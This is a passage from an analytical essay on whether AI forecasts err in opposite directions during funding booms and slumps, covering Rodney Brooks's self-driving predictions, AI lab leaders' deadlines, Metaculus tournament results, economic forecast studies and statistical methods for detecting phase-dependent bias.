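Forecasts made during the boom erred in both directions. Executives named dates that were years too early, while Brooks, writing about the same technology in the same months, named one about eight years too late. There is a similar split between Musk and Waymo in the recovery, though Waymo is not always cautious. It beat the target it had set before the new year and then, while raising $16 billion, announced a bigger one that it will probably miss. It also planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026 but had no permit by the middle of that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*).

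### Pessimism during the slump

If slumps make forecasters too cautious, some robotaxi forecasts made from 2020 to 2024 should now look too pessimistic. The clearest examples are from Brooks, who wrote in January 2022 that things would go "even slower than I thought four years ago". He also described 2021, the date he had given in 2018 for a robotaxi service with fixed stops, as "wildly optimistic".

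In January 2024, shortly after Cruise's suspension, he said no self-driving cars had been deployed, and he kept 2032 as the earliest date for a service as flexible as an ordinary taxi. Within a year Waymo had a service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like" the one he had described. He also told readers that another AI winter might be just around the corner. Corporate investment in AI instead rose by about a quarter in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. He had said only that a winter might come, so this was more a warning than a failed forecast.

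This is some support for the view that slumps lead forecasters to underestimate progress. But Brooks chose 2032 in January 2018, when enthusiasm was high, so the slump can't have caused him to pick too late a date. At most, it made him more confident in that date.

Other pessimists left fewer forecasts to check, because a company that closes its self-driving programme has no reason to publish a date for when the technology will work. Most of the slump's pessimism is therefore recorded in business decisions. General Motors gave up on Cruise just before the year in which Waymo's rides more than tripled. The decision may still have been sound, since the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million.

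### What Brooks got right and wrong

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 to counter what he saw as irrational excitement about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to grade them every January until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. The table lists the ones most relevant to AI.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | What happened |
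|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | Not before 2021 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities by October 2026 |
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models in 2023, by his own grading |
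| A widely used conversational agent with long-term context | 2025 | Too optimistic, by his own grading |
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | No plausible demonstration by mid-2026 |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration by mid-2026 |

He was right that the executives of 2017 were badly wrong, and few people with his standing said so at the time. In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall. Several predictions assumed that other people would take obvious intermediate steps. He had expected freeways to get special lanes for driverless cars and garages to let cars park themselves, because both seemed much easier than driving in traffic. By 2022 he had noticed that almost nobody was working on either. He blamed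 the promise of full self-driving for making these steps look unnecessary.

Brooks answers "No and yes" when asked whether he saw language models coming. He had predicted that something big would arrive in AI no earlier than 2023, and that someone would already have published the main idea. Language models fit both predictions, but he says he had no idea they would be the big thing and was lucky with the year. In January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT, he wrote that there was something going on with large language models, "but nothing as astounding or important as people imagine".

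His choice of subjects helped his record. He made predictions about cars, robots, conversation and rockets, but none about mathematics or programming, where AI has advanced fastest. Someone with the same temperament who had predicted when AI would prove a famous conjecture would probably have a much worse record. His results are good evidence that people underestimate how long machines will take to handle streets and homes, but they show little about AI forecasts in general.

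### Complaints about his grading

When Brooks published his 2025 scorecard, many readers on the technology forum Hacker News thought he had graded himself too generously. In their discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a commenter called rexreed objected to the form of the predictions, pointing out that someone who says flying cars will be common no earlier than 2025 is still correct if they become common in 2060.

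This is a real weakness, because a "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens sooner. Formally, Brooks could err only by underestimating progress. When he says he was too optimistic, he is treating his earliest dates as best guesses. Another commenter, Denzel, defended the dates as a reply to executives who expected the same things much sooner. That defence works for predictions that contradicted a specific promise, such as those about driverless taxis, but less well for predictions about things few companies had promised, such as a robot as faithful as a dog, which Brooks doesn't expect before 2048.

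The other main complaint was about Waymo. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, Brooks (2025) announced that he had added a category to his own rules, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened early but, in his view, are not what people were promised. He put Waymo's service there because remote staff help the cars. The commenter sashank_1509 replied that by this standard Brooks could keep denying that Waymo's cars drive themselves until the company disconnected them from the internet.

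Brooks stated the standard in January 2022, well before Waymo's success in San Francisco, so he did not invent it to escape a bad grade. He wrote then that "self driving" originally meant nobody in the loop at a company office. But his 2018 note on the prediction described the service from a passenger's point of view, as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do.

How much help the cars need also matters. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed they needed it every few miles. According to California data for the third quarter of 2026, the cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 206 miles. Some help may happen without a stop, and the rate may have been higher in 2024. Even so, a car that needs a person about four times in every 100 rides is doing nearly all the driving, so the 2032 prediction should probably count as eight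 years too late.

His grade for language models is harder to defend. In January 2022 he listed the candidates for the next big thing, including transformers, the kind of network language models run on, and complained that they all seemed to derive from deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came along, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction". Nothing else came along, but two years later he marked the prediction correct.

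In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks settled seven predictions before they were due, including the one about 50 cities. He reasoned that Waymo would have ten cities by the end of 2026 and could not multiply that by five in a year. Waymo already had 15 by October, so his estimate was too low. His conclusion will probably still hold, since adding all 15 cities on Waymo's list would bring the total only to 30. But the outcome could depend on how one counts cities, because several Phoenix suburbs are among the 100 biggest US cities.

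### Working is not the same as widespread

Much of the argument over Waymo is about which event a forecast refers to. Google started the project in January 2009. In 2019 Waymo began carrying some passengers in Chandler, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. By 2024 it ran a service in San Francisco much like an ordinary taxi firm's, but it still covers only a small part of the United States.

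Suppose that in 2016 someone predicted "self-driving taxis by 2021". If a few driverless rides in one suburb are enough, the signed error is −2 years, meaning the taxis arrived earlier than predicted. If the taxis must work throughout a large part of a major city, the error is about +3. If they must be available in most big American cities, it is at least +5 and still growing. The forecaster may have meant any of these, and a grader can make the forecast look too cautious or too bold by choosing among them.

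Gwern, another of the Hacker News commenters, argued that whether self-driving cars exist depends only on the best one. That is the right test for a capability, but wide use depends on much else. Brooks similarly says that research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy each have their own speed, and that people often assume these speeds are the same.

Waymo's recent history shows some of what holds deployment back. Its expansion to San Diego and Sacramento needed approval from California's regulator, which came in August 2026. After several safety incidents, Waymo stopped using freeways from May until the end of July. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and some cars blocked junctions. Even successful launches happen in stages. According to Waymo's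 *From the road* (2026), service in San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September, but the general public there could not download the app and hail a ride until the middle of October.

The economics are also unproven. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's California miles were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new areas. The need for remote help rises with miles driven, with or without a passenger, so empty miles use staff time as well as electricity.

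Unlike a mathematical proof, a self-driving car service needs permits and a fleet. This helps explain why forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics while executives overestimated its progress in driving, in some of the same years and under the same funding conditions.

### Laboratory leaders and their deadlines

Heads of AI laboratories make claims about capability and use, often in the same sentence. Grading these claims fairly requires a rule for choosing them, because anyone can find a foolish or prescient quotation. At the end of 2025, jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, graded a set of predictions about that year and collected many more about later years. The table includes every claim from that collection that came from a developer of leading AI models, or the person in charge of one, and was due by the end of 2026. The wording is as jessicata quotes it.

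| Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Overshoot |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), 2025: "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Overshoot |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), 2025: AI will write "most of the code" for Meta's coding agents in 12 to 18 months | 2026 | Probably correct |
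| Musk, 2025: digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Almost certainly an overshoot |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), 2025: AI that acts "over infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Almost certainly an overshoot |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI "capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026 | 2026 | Came true, but far too cautious |

Amodei's claim caused the most argument. Jessicata marked it false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is a poor measure of who is doing the programming. A commenter thought Amodei might well have meant lines. Another reader pointed to an evaluation that found the claim untrue by that measure even at Anthropic. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Zuckerberg was probably right, although we would need figures for Meta's own agents to be sure. Amodei seems to have been right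 about how programming would change but to have expected the change too soon.

Musk defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". AI can now beat nearly everyone at mathematics, but no robot can reliably carry a parcel up to a stranger's door and put it inside, which most nine-year-olds could do. Suleyman's "infinitely long" tasks are also some way off. METR's record time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was about three hours in May 2026, though models have improved since.

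OpenAI was wrong in the other direction. It expected very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 it released its own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If that counts as a significant discovery, as it seems to, the signed error is at least −2 years. The company underestimated progress even though it had better information about its models than anyone outside and much to gain from high expectations.

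Four of the six claims were too bold, one was about right and one was too cautious. Six is a small sample, and Musk made two of the four claims that were too bold. The rule also leaves out claims that are not yet due. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Anthropic expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in "late 2026 or early 2027", so that forecast has a few months left.

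The wider collection also leans towards overestimating progress. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, eight overestimated it and one underestimated it. Jessicata warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect striking progress. The AI Digest survey suggests this effect may be large. Its respondents answered set questions, and on balance they underestimated progress. Both groups were forecasting the same year in the same boom, so funding conditions can't explain the difference.

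Some of the failed predictions were also close. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Jessicata correctly marked this false, but AI solved one about nine months after the deadline. By comparison, the median researcher's forecast in the December 2024 survey was about 28 years too late.

### What a bold forecast can earn

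The usual explanation for executives' overshoots is that investors and customers reward optimism. Tesla is the clearest example. Reuters reports that investors have valued the company on the promise that robotaxis and humanoid robots will become its main sources of revenue, and that its shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings. When Musk and his colleagues sounded more guarded in July 2026, the shares fell by almost 10 per cent, wiping out more than $140 billion in market value. Investors may have disliked other things in the results too, but an executive who watched that happen would learn that caution lowers the share price. Brooks says many Tesla buyers also paid in advance for self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis.

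People make similar arguments about recruitment and regulation. Talented engineers want to work where they expect a breakthrough soon, and politicians listen more carefully to a company that says it will soon build something powerful. Both arguments are plausible but harder to test than the effect on a share price. Politicians' attention could also bring the company either subsidies or strict new rules.

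Companies sometimes have reason to be cautious in their promises, however. Waymo needs permits from city officials who remember Cruise, and in October 2026 it took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Regulators and lenders both have reason to care whether a company keeps its word. Brooks, a demanding critic, credited Waymo in January 2026 with a record of meeting its promises. Makers of humanoid robots had similar worries in late 2025, because they had to deliver products to customers who would notice if the robots didn't work. Billions of dollars were flowing into their industry, yet founder after founder tried to lower expectations at one of its conferences, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Brooks quotes.

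Sceptics have interests too. Brooks co-founded Robust AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he compares them favourably with Waymo's cars. He would benefit if investors lost enthusiasm for humanoids. That doesn't make him wrong, just as Amodei's position doesn't make him wrong about programming, but it is a reason to check both men's track records.

Companies still need to raise money in a slump, and individual forecasters seem to change less than the market. Musk's self-driving forecasts were too optimistic in 2015, 2019 and 2025, and in January 2024, with Cruise's cars off the road, Hiltzik was still complaining about Musk's "torrents of hype". Brooks was too pessimistic about flexible robotaxis in 2018 and remained so through the slump. The main change was in who was making forecasts. Brooks noticed that several companies on his 2017 list later postponed or withdrew their predictions,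 and others closed. Public forecasts could therefore have become more cautious on average even if none of the people still making them had changed their minds.

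## What average scores hide, and how much the record can show

If the boldest forecasters stop making public forecasts in a slump, the average public forecast becomes more cautious even though nobody has changed their mind. Averages can also mislead by staying the same while the underlying errors change direction.

Suppose an analyst collects twenty forecasts of benchmark scores. The ten from a boom are each 4 points too high, and the ten from a funding winter are each 4 points too low. The signed errors average zero, so the forecasters look unbiased. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 4 points. The table compares this invented record with two others that have the same mean absolute error.

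| Record | Boom errors | Winter errors | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite errors | All +4 | All −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Constant optimism | All +4 | All +4 | +4 | 4 |
| Scatter | Half +4, half −4 | Half +4, half −4 | 0 | 4 |

Even someone who knows both averages can't tell opposite errors from scatter. A Brier score doesn't help either. But a regression of signed error on phase does separate the three records:

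signed error = *a* + *b* × boom + noise

The variable "boom" is 1 for a forecast made in a boom and 0 for one made in a winter. The estimate of *a* is the average error in winters, and the estimate of *b* is how much higher the average error is in booms. Opposite errors give *a* = −4 and *b* = 8, constant optimism gives *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, and scatter gives 0 for both.

If forecasts overshoot in booms and undershoot in winters, *a* must be negative and *a* + *b* positive. A positive *b* alone doesn't show this pattern, because forecasters who overshoot by 10 points in booms and by 2 in winters have *b* = 8. Raising their winter forecasts would make them overshoot more.

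For forecasts of a single event's date, the regression also needs a term for the year of the forecast. If people always predict that the event is the same number of years away, their errors fall by one year with every year that passes. Without that term, the regression would attribute part of the fall to the change from boom to winter.

### A tournament with no bias on average

Errors cancelled in this way in an AI forecasting tournament that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned on Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers, and an analyst writing for Open Philanthropy (2023) checked the forecasts on those questions for bias.

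Each forecast assigned probabilities to a range of possible values, so the analysis measured the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell. If a result fell at the 90th percentile, forecasters had put a 90 per cent chance on a lower value. If forecasters are unbiased and judge their uncertainty well, results should be spread evenly across the percentiles. The 69 results together were consistent with an even spread.

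The direction of the errors varied by subject. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of machine-learning papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, but that could easily have been chance. Someone who relied on the pooled result would not have raised the benchmark forecasts, although they were too low.

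Forecasters answered all these questions in the same tournament, so differences in funding are unlikely to explain the split. The split still matters when comparing booms with slumps, because the mix of questions can change between them. Suppose forecasters always guess 4 points too low on benchmarks and 4 points too high on everything else. Their average error would be −2.4 in a boom tournament with eight benchmark questions and two others, and +2.4 in a slump tournament with two benchmark questions and eight others. The difference would look like an effect of funding, but it would come entirely from the choice of questions.

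The analyst, who was not speaking for the organisation, doubts that every measure tracked AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers appearing in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on a field's growth. Overestimates of these measures are weak evidence that people expect too much of AI.

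The direction of error for each subject has also changed since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey about 2025 were far too low. Ajeya Cotra, who took part, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. If she had responded to the tournament by raising her benchmark forecasts and lowering her economic ones, both errors would have been larger.

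### Scores without a direction

Forecasts can score about as well as perfect calibration would predict and still be biased in one direction. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covers 41 questions about whether some development in AI would happen by a given date. The crowd's Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 expected if the same probabilities had been perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did.

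If the questions were independent, the chance of a count of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5 per cent. They were probably not independent, since a general slowdown in AI would affect many of them at once, and Dillon calls the evidence of excessive optimism weak. He also examined 16 questions with numerical answers, of which eight implied faster progress than the crowd expected and eight implied slower progress, so the forecasts showed no apparent lean towards optimism or pessimism. But the crowd was far too confident in both directions, since only two of the 16 results fell within the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have been.

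Reports of Metaculus's accuracy usually omit the direction of its errors. In 2023 Metaculus analysed 152 AI questions, of which 64 had yes-or-no answers. The community's Brier score on those 64 was 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to successful forecasters scored 0.182. Both are better than the 0.25 from always answering "50 per cent". Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, found decent accuracy on 22 questions. These results are good evidence that the forecasts contain information, but they don't show whether a reader should adjust a forecast up or down.

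Counts of hits and misses have the same limitation. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. For the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the State of AI Report (2026) gives 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57 per cent with half credit for partial hits.

The yearly scores range from 44 per cent for 2018 to 75 per cent for 2019, both boom years. Predictions from 2022 and 2023, when investment fell, together scored 61 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for all the other years. That difference is too small to mean anything. Each year has only six to ten graded predictions, so one more correct prediction would raise a year's score by 10 to 17 percentage points.

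The percentages also count misses in opposite directions the same way. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year was too early. Another prediction, that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, missed because investment held up. A hit can also hide an error, because a prediction that revenue will pass $1 billion counts as a hit whether revenue reaches $1.1 billion or $10 billion.

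The forecasters think their misses were mostly about timing, and several of the examples they cite happened later than predicted. All the predictions and verdicts are public, so anyone could sort the 23 misses by direction. But only six of those misses come from 2022 and 2023, too few for a useful comparison of boom and slump.

### Growth forecasts in recessions and recoveries

Economists have much more data on whether errors change with conditions. Dovern and Jannsen (2015), in *Systematic Errors in Growth Expectations over the Business Cycle*, examined 10,677 forecasts of economic growth in 19 advanced economies for 1990 to 2013. Each forecast is the average from a panel of professionals who update their figures for the current year and the next every month. Dovern and Jannsen subtract the forecast from actual growth, so the table reverses their signs to keep overestimates positive.

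| Forecasts for | Average signed error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All years | +0.4 |
| Recession years | +2.1 |
| Recovery years | −0.5 |
| Other years of expansion | +0.1 |

The overall average of +0.4 describes none of the groups well. Forecasters greatly overestimated growth in recessions, somewhat underestimated it in recoveries, and predicted it almost exactly in ordinary expansions. The journal version of the study (Dovern and Jannsen, 2017) reports no systematic error for ordinary expansions.

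Dovern and Jannsen group forecasts by the year being predicted, whereas the belief about AI concerns the year in which the forecast was made. This makes their results weaker support than they look for the idea that errors depend on the cycle. They explain why even an ideal forecaster would look biased when forecasts are grouped by the year being predicted.

Suppose that growth is 3 per cent in a normal year and −2 per cent in a recession. A recession has a 14 per cent chance of occurring, about the share of the time that the United States spent in recession between 1950 and 2014, and nobody can see it coming. The best forecast is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

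0.86 × 3 + 0.14 × (−2) = 2.3 per cent

In a normal year this forecast is 0.7 points too low, and in a recession it is 4.3 points too high. Over many years the errors average zero. The forecaster has made no mistake, yet an analyst who sorts the forecasts by outcome will find that they were much too high in recessions.

Unlike an ideal forecaster, real forecasters overestimated growth on average. Dovern and Jannsen suggest that they may aim to be right as long as the expansion continues, perhaps because nobody blames them for missing a recession. In the example, such a forecaster would predict 3 per cent growth, which is exactly right in normal years and 5 points too high in recessions. Someone forecasting AI progress who assumes that funding will continue could make the same kind of error and look accurate until a funding winter.

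### Sorting by what happened next

If people examine forecasts only after extreme events, someone who always predicts an extreme event will look wise. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (*Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015) call this general problem the forecaster's dilemma. They ran a simulation comparing the best possible forecast with one that was deliberately 2.5 units too high every time. Over all 10,000 cases, the best forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the inflated one 2.51. Among only the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the best forecast had an error of 1.35 and the inflated one 1.16, so the worse forecast appeared better.

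*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a simpler example from a supermarket. Sales forecasts can't be negative, so when an item sells no units, its forecast was either exactly right or too high. A manager who checks only the unsold items will always conclude that the forecasts were too optimistic. Tichy recommends grouping forecasts by the predicted value, not by the result.

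Sorting AI forecasts by the phase of their target date is a problem because disappointing progress is part of what people mean by a winter. For example, I. J. Good's 1962 forecast of an intelligence explosion in 1978 was made during a boom and overshot, as the common belief predicts. An analyst who sorted it by target date would count it as an overshoot for a winter, and could mistake it for evidence against that belief.

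An analyst can avoid this by sorting forecasts only on information that was public at the time. A forecaster who uses all the available information well already accounts for whether money is plentiful, so her errors should average zero both in years that everyone knew were booms and in years that everyone knew were slumps. If they don't, and there are enough independent cases, she is misjudging something.

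A survey of German manufacturers comes closer to this standard. *Can Firms see into the Future?* (Massenot and Pettinicchi, 2017) uses about 1.1 million pairs of expectations and results from 1980 to 2014. Firms said whether they expected business to improve, stay the same or deteriorate over the next six months. The average error was −0.004 on a scale from −2 to +2, so the firms as a group had almost no bias. But they were unusually over-optimistic at peaks, just before business turned down, and unusually over-pessimistic at troughs. On a 100-point scale that the survey added in 2005, the difference was about 4 points in each direction.

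Hindsight affects that result too, because a month counts as a peak only if business declined afterwards. Another of their findings avoids this problem. Firms tended to be too optimistic just after their business had improved and too pessimistic just after it had worsened. They knew which way their business had recently moved when they answered, so this is evidence that they extrapolated too far. Older firms did so less, but at the estimated rate of learning the error would take more than seven centuries to disappear.

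The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts are an even cleaner case, because the bank announces its target in advance. Earlier studies had generally found no bias in these forecasts. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, divided them by whether inflation was above or below the target when the bank made them. Forecasts for one and three quarters ahead were too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above.

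The German firms expected recent conditions to last longer than they did, while the bank expected inflation to return to normal sooner than it did. AI forecasters could make either error, overshooting if they extrapolate a boom that then ends, or undershooting if they expect progress to return to its usual pace and it doesn't. The economic studies are good evidence that pooled averages can conceal opposite errors, but they don't show which error to expect in an AI boom.

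### Forecasts that nobody can grade yet

Whether anyone can grade a forecast of a date also depends on whether the date is too early or too late. The table shows what a grader can find today.

| | The event has happened | The event has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast date has passed | Overshoot, undershoot or correct | Overshoot |
| The forecast date is still to come | Undershoot | No grade yet |

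Human-level AI has not happened, so every forecast of it whose date has passed was too early. The bold forecasts of the 1960s therefore count as failures, while the votes for "more than 50 years" at the AI@50 conference in 2006 can't be graded yet. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, those votes will have been at least 21 years too late, and Marvin Minsky's 1967 forecast, assuming it meant 1997, will have been 38 years too early.

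Recent surveys about particular tasks have the opposite problem, because most of their dates are still to come. So forecasts from the early boom look too bold and forecasts from the present boom look too cautious, partly because of when people grade them. The timing of the grading can't explain the forecasts that were too low in the 2021 benchmark contest, because participants predicted scores for fixed days that have all passed.

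Dillon reduced the problem by including questions that were still open. Of 41 Metaculus questions that asked for a date, seven had been settled, six of them earlier than the crowd's median. On its own, that suggests a large undershoot. He then looked at how likely the crowd had thought each of the 41 was to be settled by then. It had given 11 of them a chance of at least 25 per cent. Those probabilities implied that about six or more of the 11 should have been settled, but only four were. By this measure the crowd slightly overshot, although one doubtful case could change the result.

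Some outcomes are also missing because nobody has recorded them. Someone who wrote many AI questions on Metaculus told Dillon that he intended to settle up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so. Dillon's whole analysis used 64 settled questions, so another 40 could easily have changed the results.

### Five cases at most

Phases are harder still to compare because there are so few forecasts from the winters. Muehlhauser's collection has only three from 1971 to 1992. A random sample of papers and magazines from every year might turn up more, but more forecasts would not solve the main statistical problem, which is that forecasts from the same phase tend to be wrong together.

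When language models improved suddenly, nearly everyone who had recently made a benchmark forecast was too low. A hundred such forecasts are not a hundred separate tests. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of *r*, then *n* forecasts contain about as much information about the average error as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasts provide about as much information as two independent ones, and so do a thousand. Bigger surveys show more precisely what people thought in one phase, but they hardly improve the estimate of how phases differ.

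The most sceptical view of the record therefore treats each phase as roughly one case, because forecasters within a phase shared the same evidence and met the same surprises. It also counts the whole period since about 2012 as one case, because language models surprised forecasters in both the 2021 boom and the slump that followed, which leaves five cases in total.

| Period | Direction the common belief predicts | What the record contains |
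|---|---|---|
| Early boom | Overshoot | Large overshoots by prominent researchers |
| First winter | Undershoot | Hardly any forecasts |
| Expert-systems boom | Overshoot | Large promises, few with dates |
| Second winter | Undershoot | Errors in both directions |
| Since about 2012 | Mainly overshoot | Mainly undershoots in graded forecasts |

Suppose funding has no effect and the direction of error in each period is as random as a coin flip. The chance that all five directions match the belief is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, about 3 per cent. There are five ways to have exactly one exception, so the chance of at most one is 6 in 32, about 19 per cent. The recent undershoots already look like an exception. Even if historians found new evidence that the other four periods all fit the belief, a match at least that good would still happen by chance almost one time in five.

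Formal methods for very small samples lead to a similar conclusion. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for data that fall into a few independent groups. The analyst estimates the effect in each group and averages the estimates, then reverses their signs in every possible combination and counts how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the original. With five groups, there are 32 combinations. The original signs and their complete reversal always give averages equally far from zero, so the share counted can't fall below 2 in 32, or 6.25 per cent. The test therefore needs at least six groups to meet the usual 5 per cent threshold.

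The test also requires an estimate of the effect within each group. A group that contains only boom forecasts can't be used to compare booms with winters, so each boom has to be paired with the slump that followed it. This gives three groups: the early boom and first winter, the expert-systems boom and second winter, and the deep-learning boom and the dip of 2022 and 2023. Three groups allow only eight combinations, and the rarest possible result has a chance of 2 in 8, or 25 per cent, so no pattern in the forecasts could pass the test.

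This argument is convincing against anyone who claims to know how many years to add to a boom forecast, but it is a weaker defence of the belief itself. Although five cases are too few to establish a tendency, one clear exception is enough to refute a rule that is supposed to hold in every boom. Shorter cycles in particular technologies, such as self-driving cars, can add cases, but they are not fully independent of the larger cycle because they share some of its investors and techniques.

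### A test that could separate the explanations

A proper test would put the same kinds of questions to the same people at regular intervals, in booms and in slumps. Keeping the same people matters because companies withdraw their forecasts or close when conditions worsen, as happened in the self-driving car industry. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to run its expert panel for three years (*Introducing LEAP*). In 2026 it repeated a question from the panel's first survey for the first time, which allows the kind of comparison the test needs. But three years may not include a slump. The AI Futures Project's yearly survey could run longer, but its respondents choose which questions to answer, and their choices may change with the mood about AI.

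Panel members could forecast the same measures 12 and 24 months ahead, for example every January and July. They would give a median and a range, so that the organisers could score both direction and confidence. The organisers would analyse benchmarks, revenue and practical uses such as driverless rides separately. As AI approached full marks on a benchmark, they would have to replace it with a new one, under a rule written beforehand. The outcomes should not depend on a later vote by experts, because a boom could influence the voters as well as the forecasters.

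The organisers would also publish their definition of a slump at the start, perhaps a fall in worldwide AI investment over the latest four reported quarters compared with the previous four. They would need a separate measure of public mood, since money and excitement moved in opposite directions in 2022. They would grade forecasts only once their target dates arrived, and would include those from people who had left the panel.

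The regression would compare each person with herself:

signed error = person + type of question + *b* × boom + noise

The "person" term accounts for a forecaster's usual optimism or caution, and the "type of question" term accounts for the tendency to underestimate some subjects and overestimate others. *b* then measures the remaining difference between booms and slumps. The analyst would still have to treat all the forecasts from one boom and the following slump as a single group.

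Collecting six groups would take a long time, because AI has had only three such cycles since 1956. Running the panel in several countries and for several technologies would speed this up if their funding rose and fell at different times, as American and South Korean AI funding did around 1990, but the test could still take decades.

An experiment could answer part of the question within two years. The organisers would randomly assign several thousand forecasters to read one of two accurate accounts, one of where AI investment had recently grown and the other of where it had fallen, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment would be random, a difference between the groups' forecasts would show that news about money changes what people expect. Once the target dates had passed, the organisers could see which group was closer. But a short text can't reproduce the pressures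 of a real boom, when a researcher's grant or a founder's next funding round may depend on what they predict.

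## Investment as a cause of progress

Investment can affect how fast AI improves, and news of it may also affect what people forecast. Companies with more money can buy more computing power and hire more researchers. If this makes AI improve faster, forecasters who don't foresee a boom's spending will predict too little progress, even if they judge the technology perfectly. Forecasters who expect the spending to continue will predict too much progress if it stops.

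### Splitting an error in two

Suppose that progress equals investment multiplied by the progress that each unit of investment buys, which we can call the return. Let *F* be the investment a forecaster expects and *A* the actual investment. Let *p* be the return she expects and *q* the actual return. Her error then has two parts:

signed error = *pF* − *qA* = *p* × (*F* − *A*) + (*p* − *q*) × *A*

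The first part comes from a wrong guess about investment, and the second from a wrong guess about what that investment achieves.

For example, a forecaster expects companies to spend $100 billion and each billion to add 0.3 points to a benchmark score, so she forecasts a gain of 30 points. Companies instead spend $200 billion, each billion adds only 0.2 points, and the score rises by 40. Her signed error (forecast minus outcome) is −10 points, with −30 from underestimating investment and +20 from overestimating the return. Because these errors partly cancel, she looks only slightly too cautious even though she was badly wrong about both.

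If she keeps the same assumptions for the following year and spending drops to $50 billion, the score rises by only 10 points. Her error is now +20 points, with 15 from investment and 5 from the return. She is no more optimistic than before, but her undershoot has become an overshoot because spending fell.

The split depends partly on the order of the calculation. If we value the missing investment at the actual return instead of the expected one, the two parts of the first error are −20 and +10. For growth rates, we can avoid this dependence by dividing each forecast by its outcome, because the total is then the product of the two ratios.

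The two parts may have had opposite signs in the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned. If forecasters overestimated computing power but underestimated benchmark scores, they must have greatly underestimated what developers would achieve with the computing power available. The supercomputer questions make this weak evidence, though.

### The cost of training a model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known long-range forecast of AI spending. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and when a developer could afford it. Her median date for such an AI was 2050. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that this cost would then double every two years until 2040. After that, she assumed, growth would slow until the cost reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's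 GDP.

Two years later, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered a similar question. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports their median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 as $35 million. Developers had already spent more than that on a single run by the time the paper came out in 2023. Many of the superforecasters had estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor.

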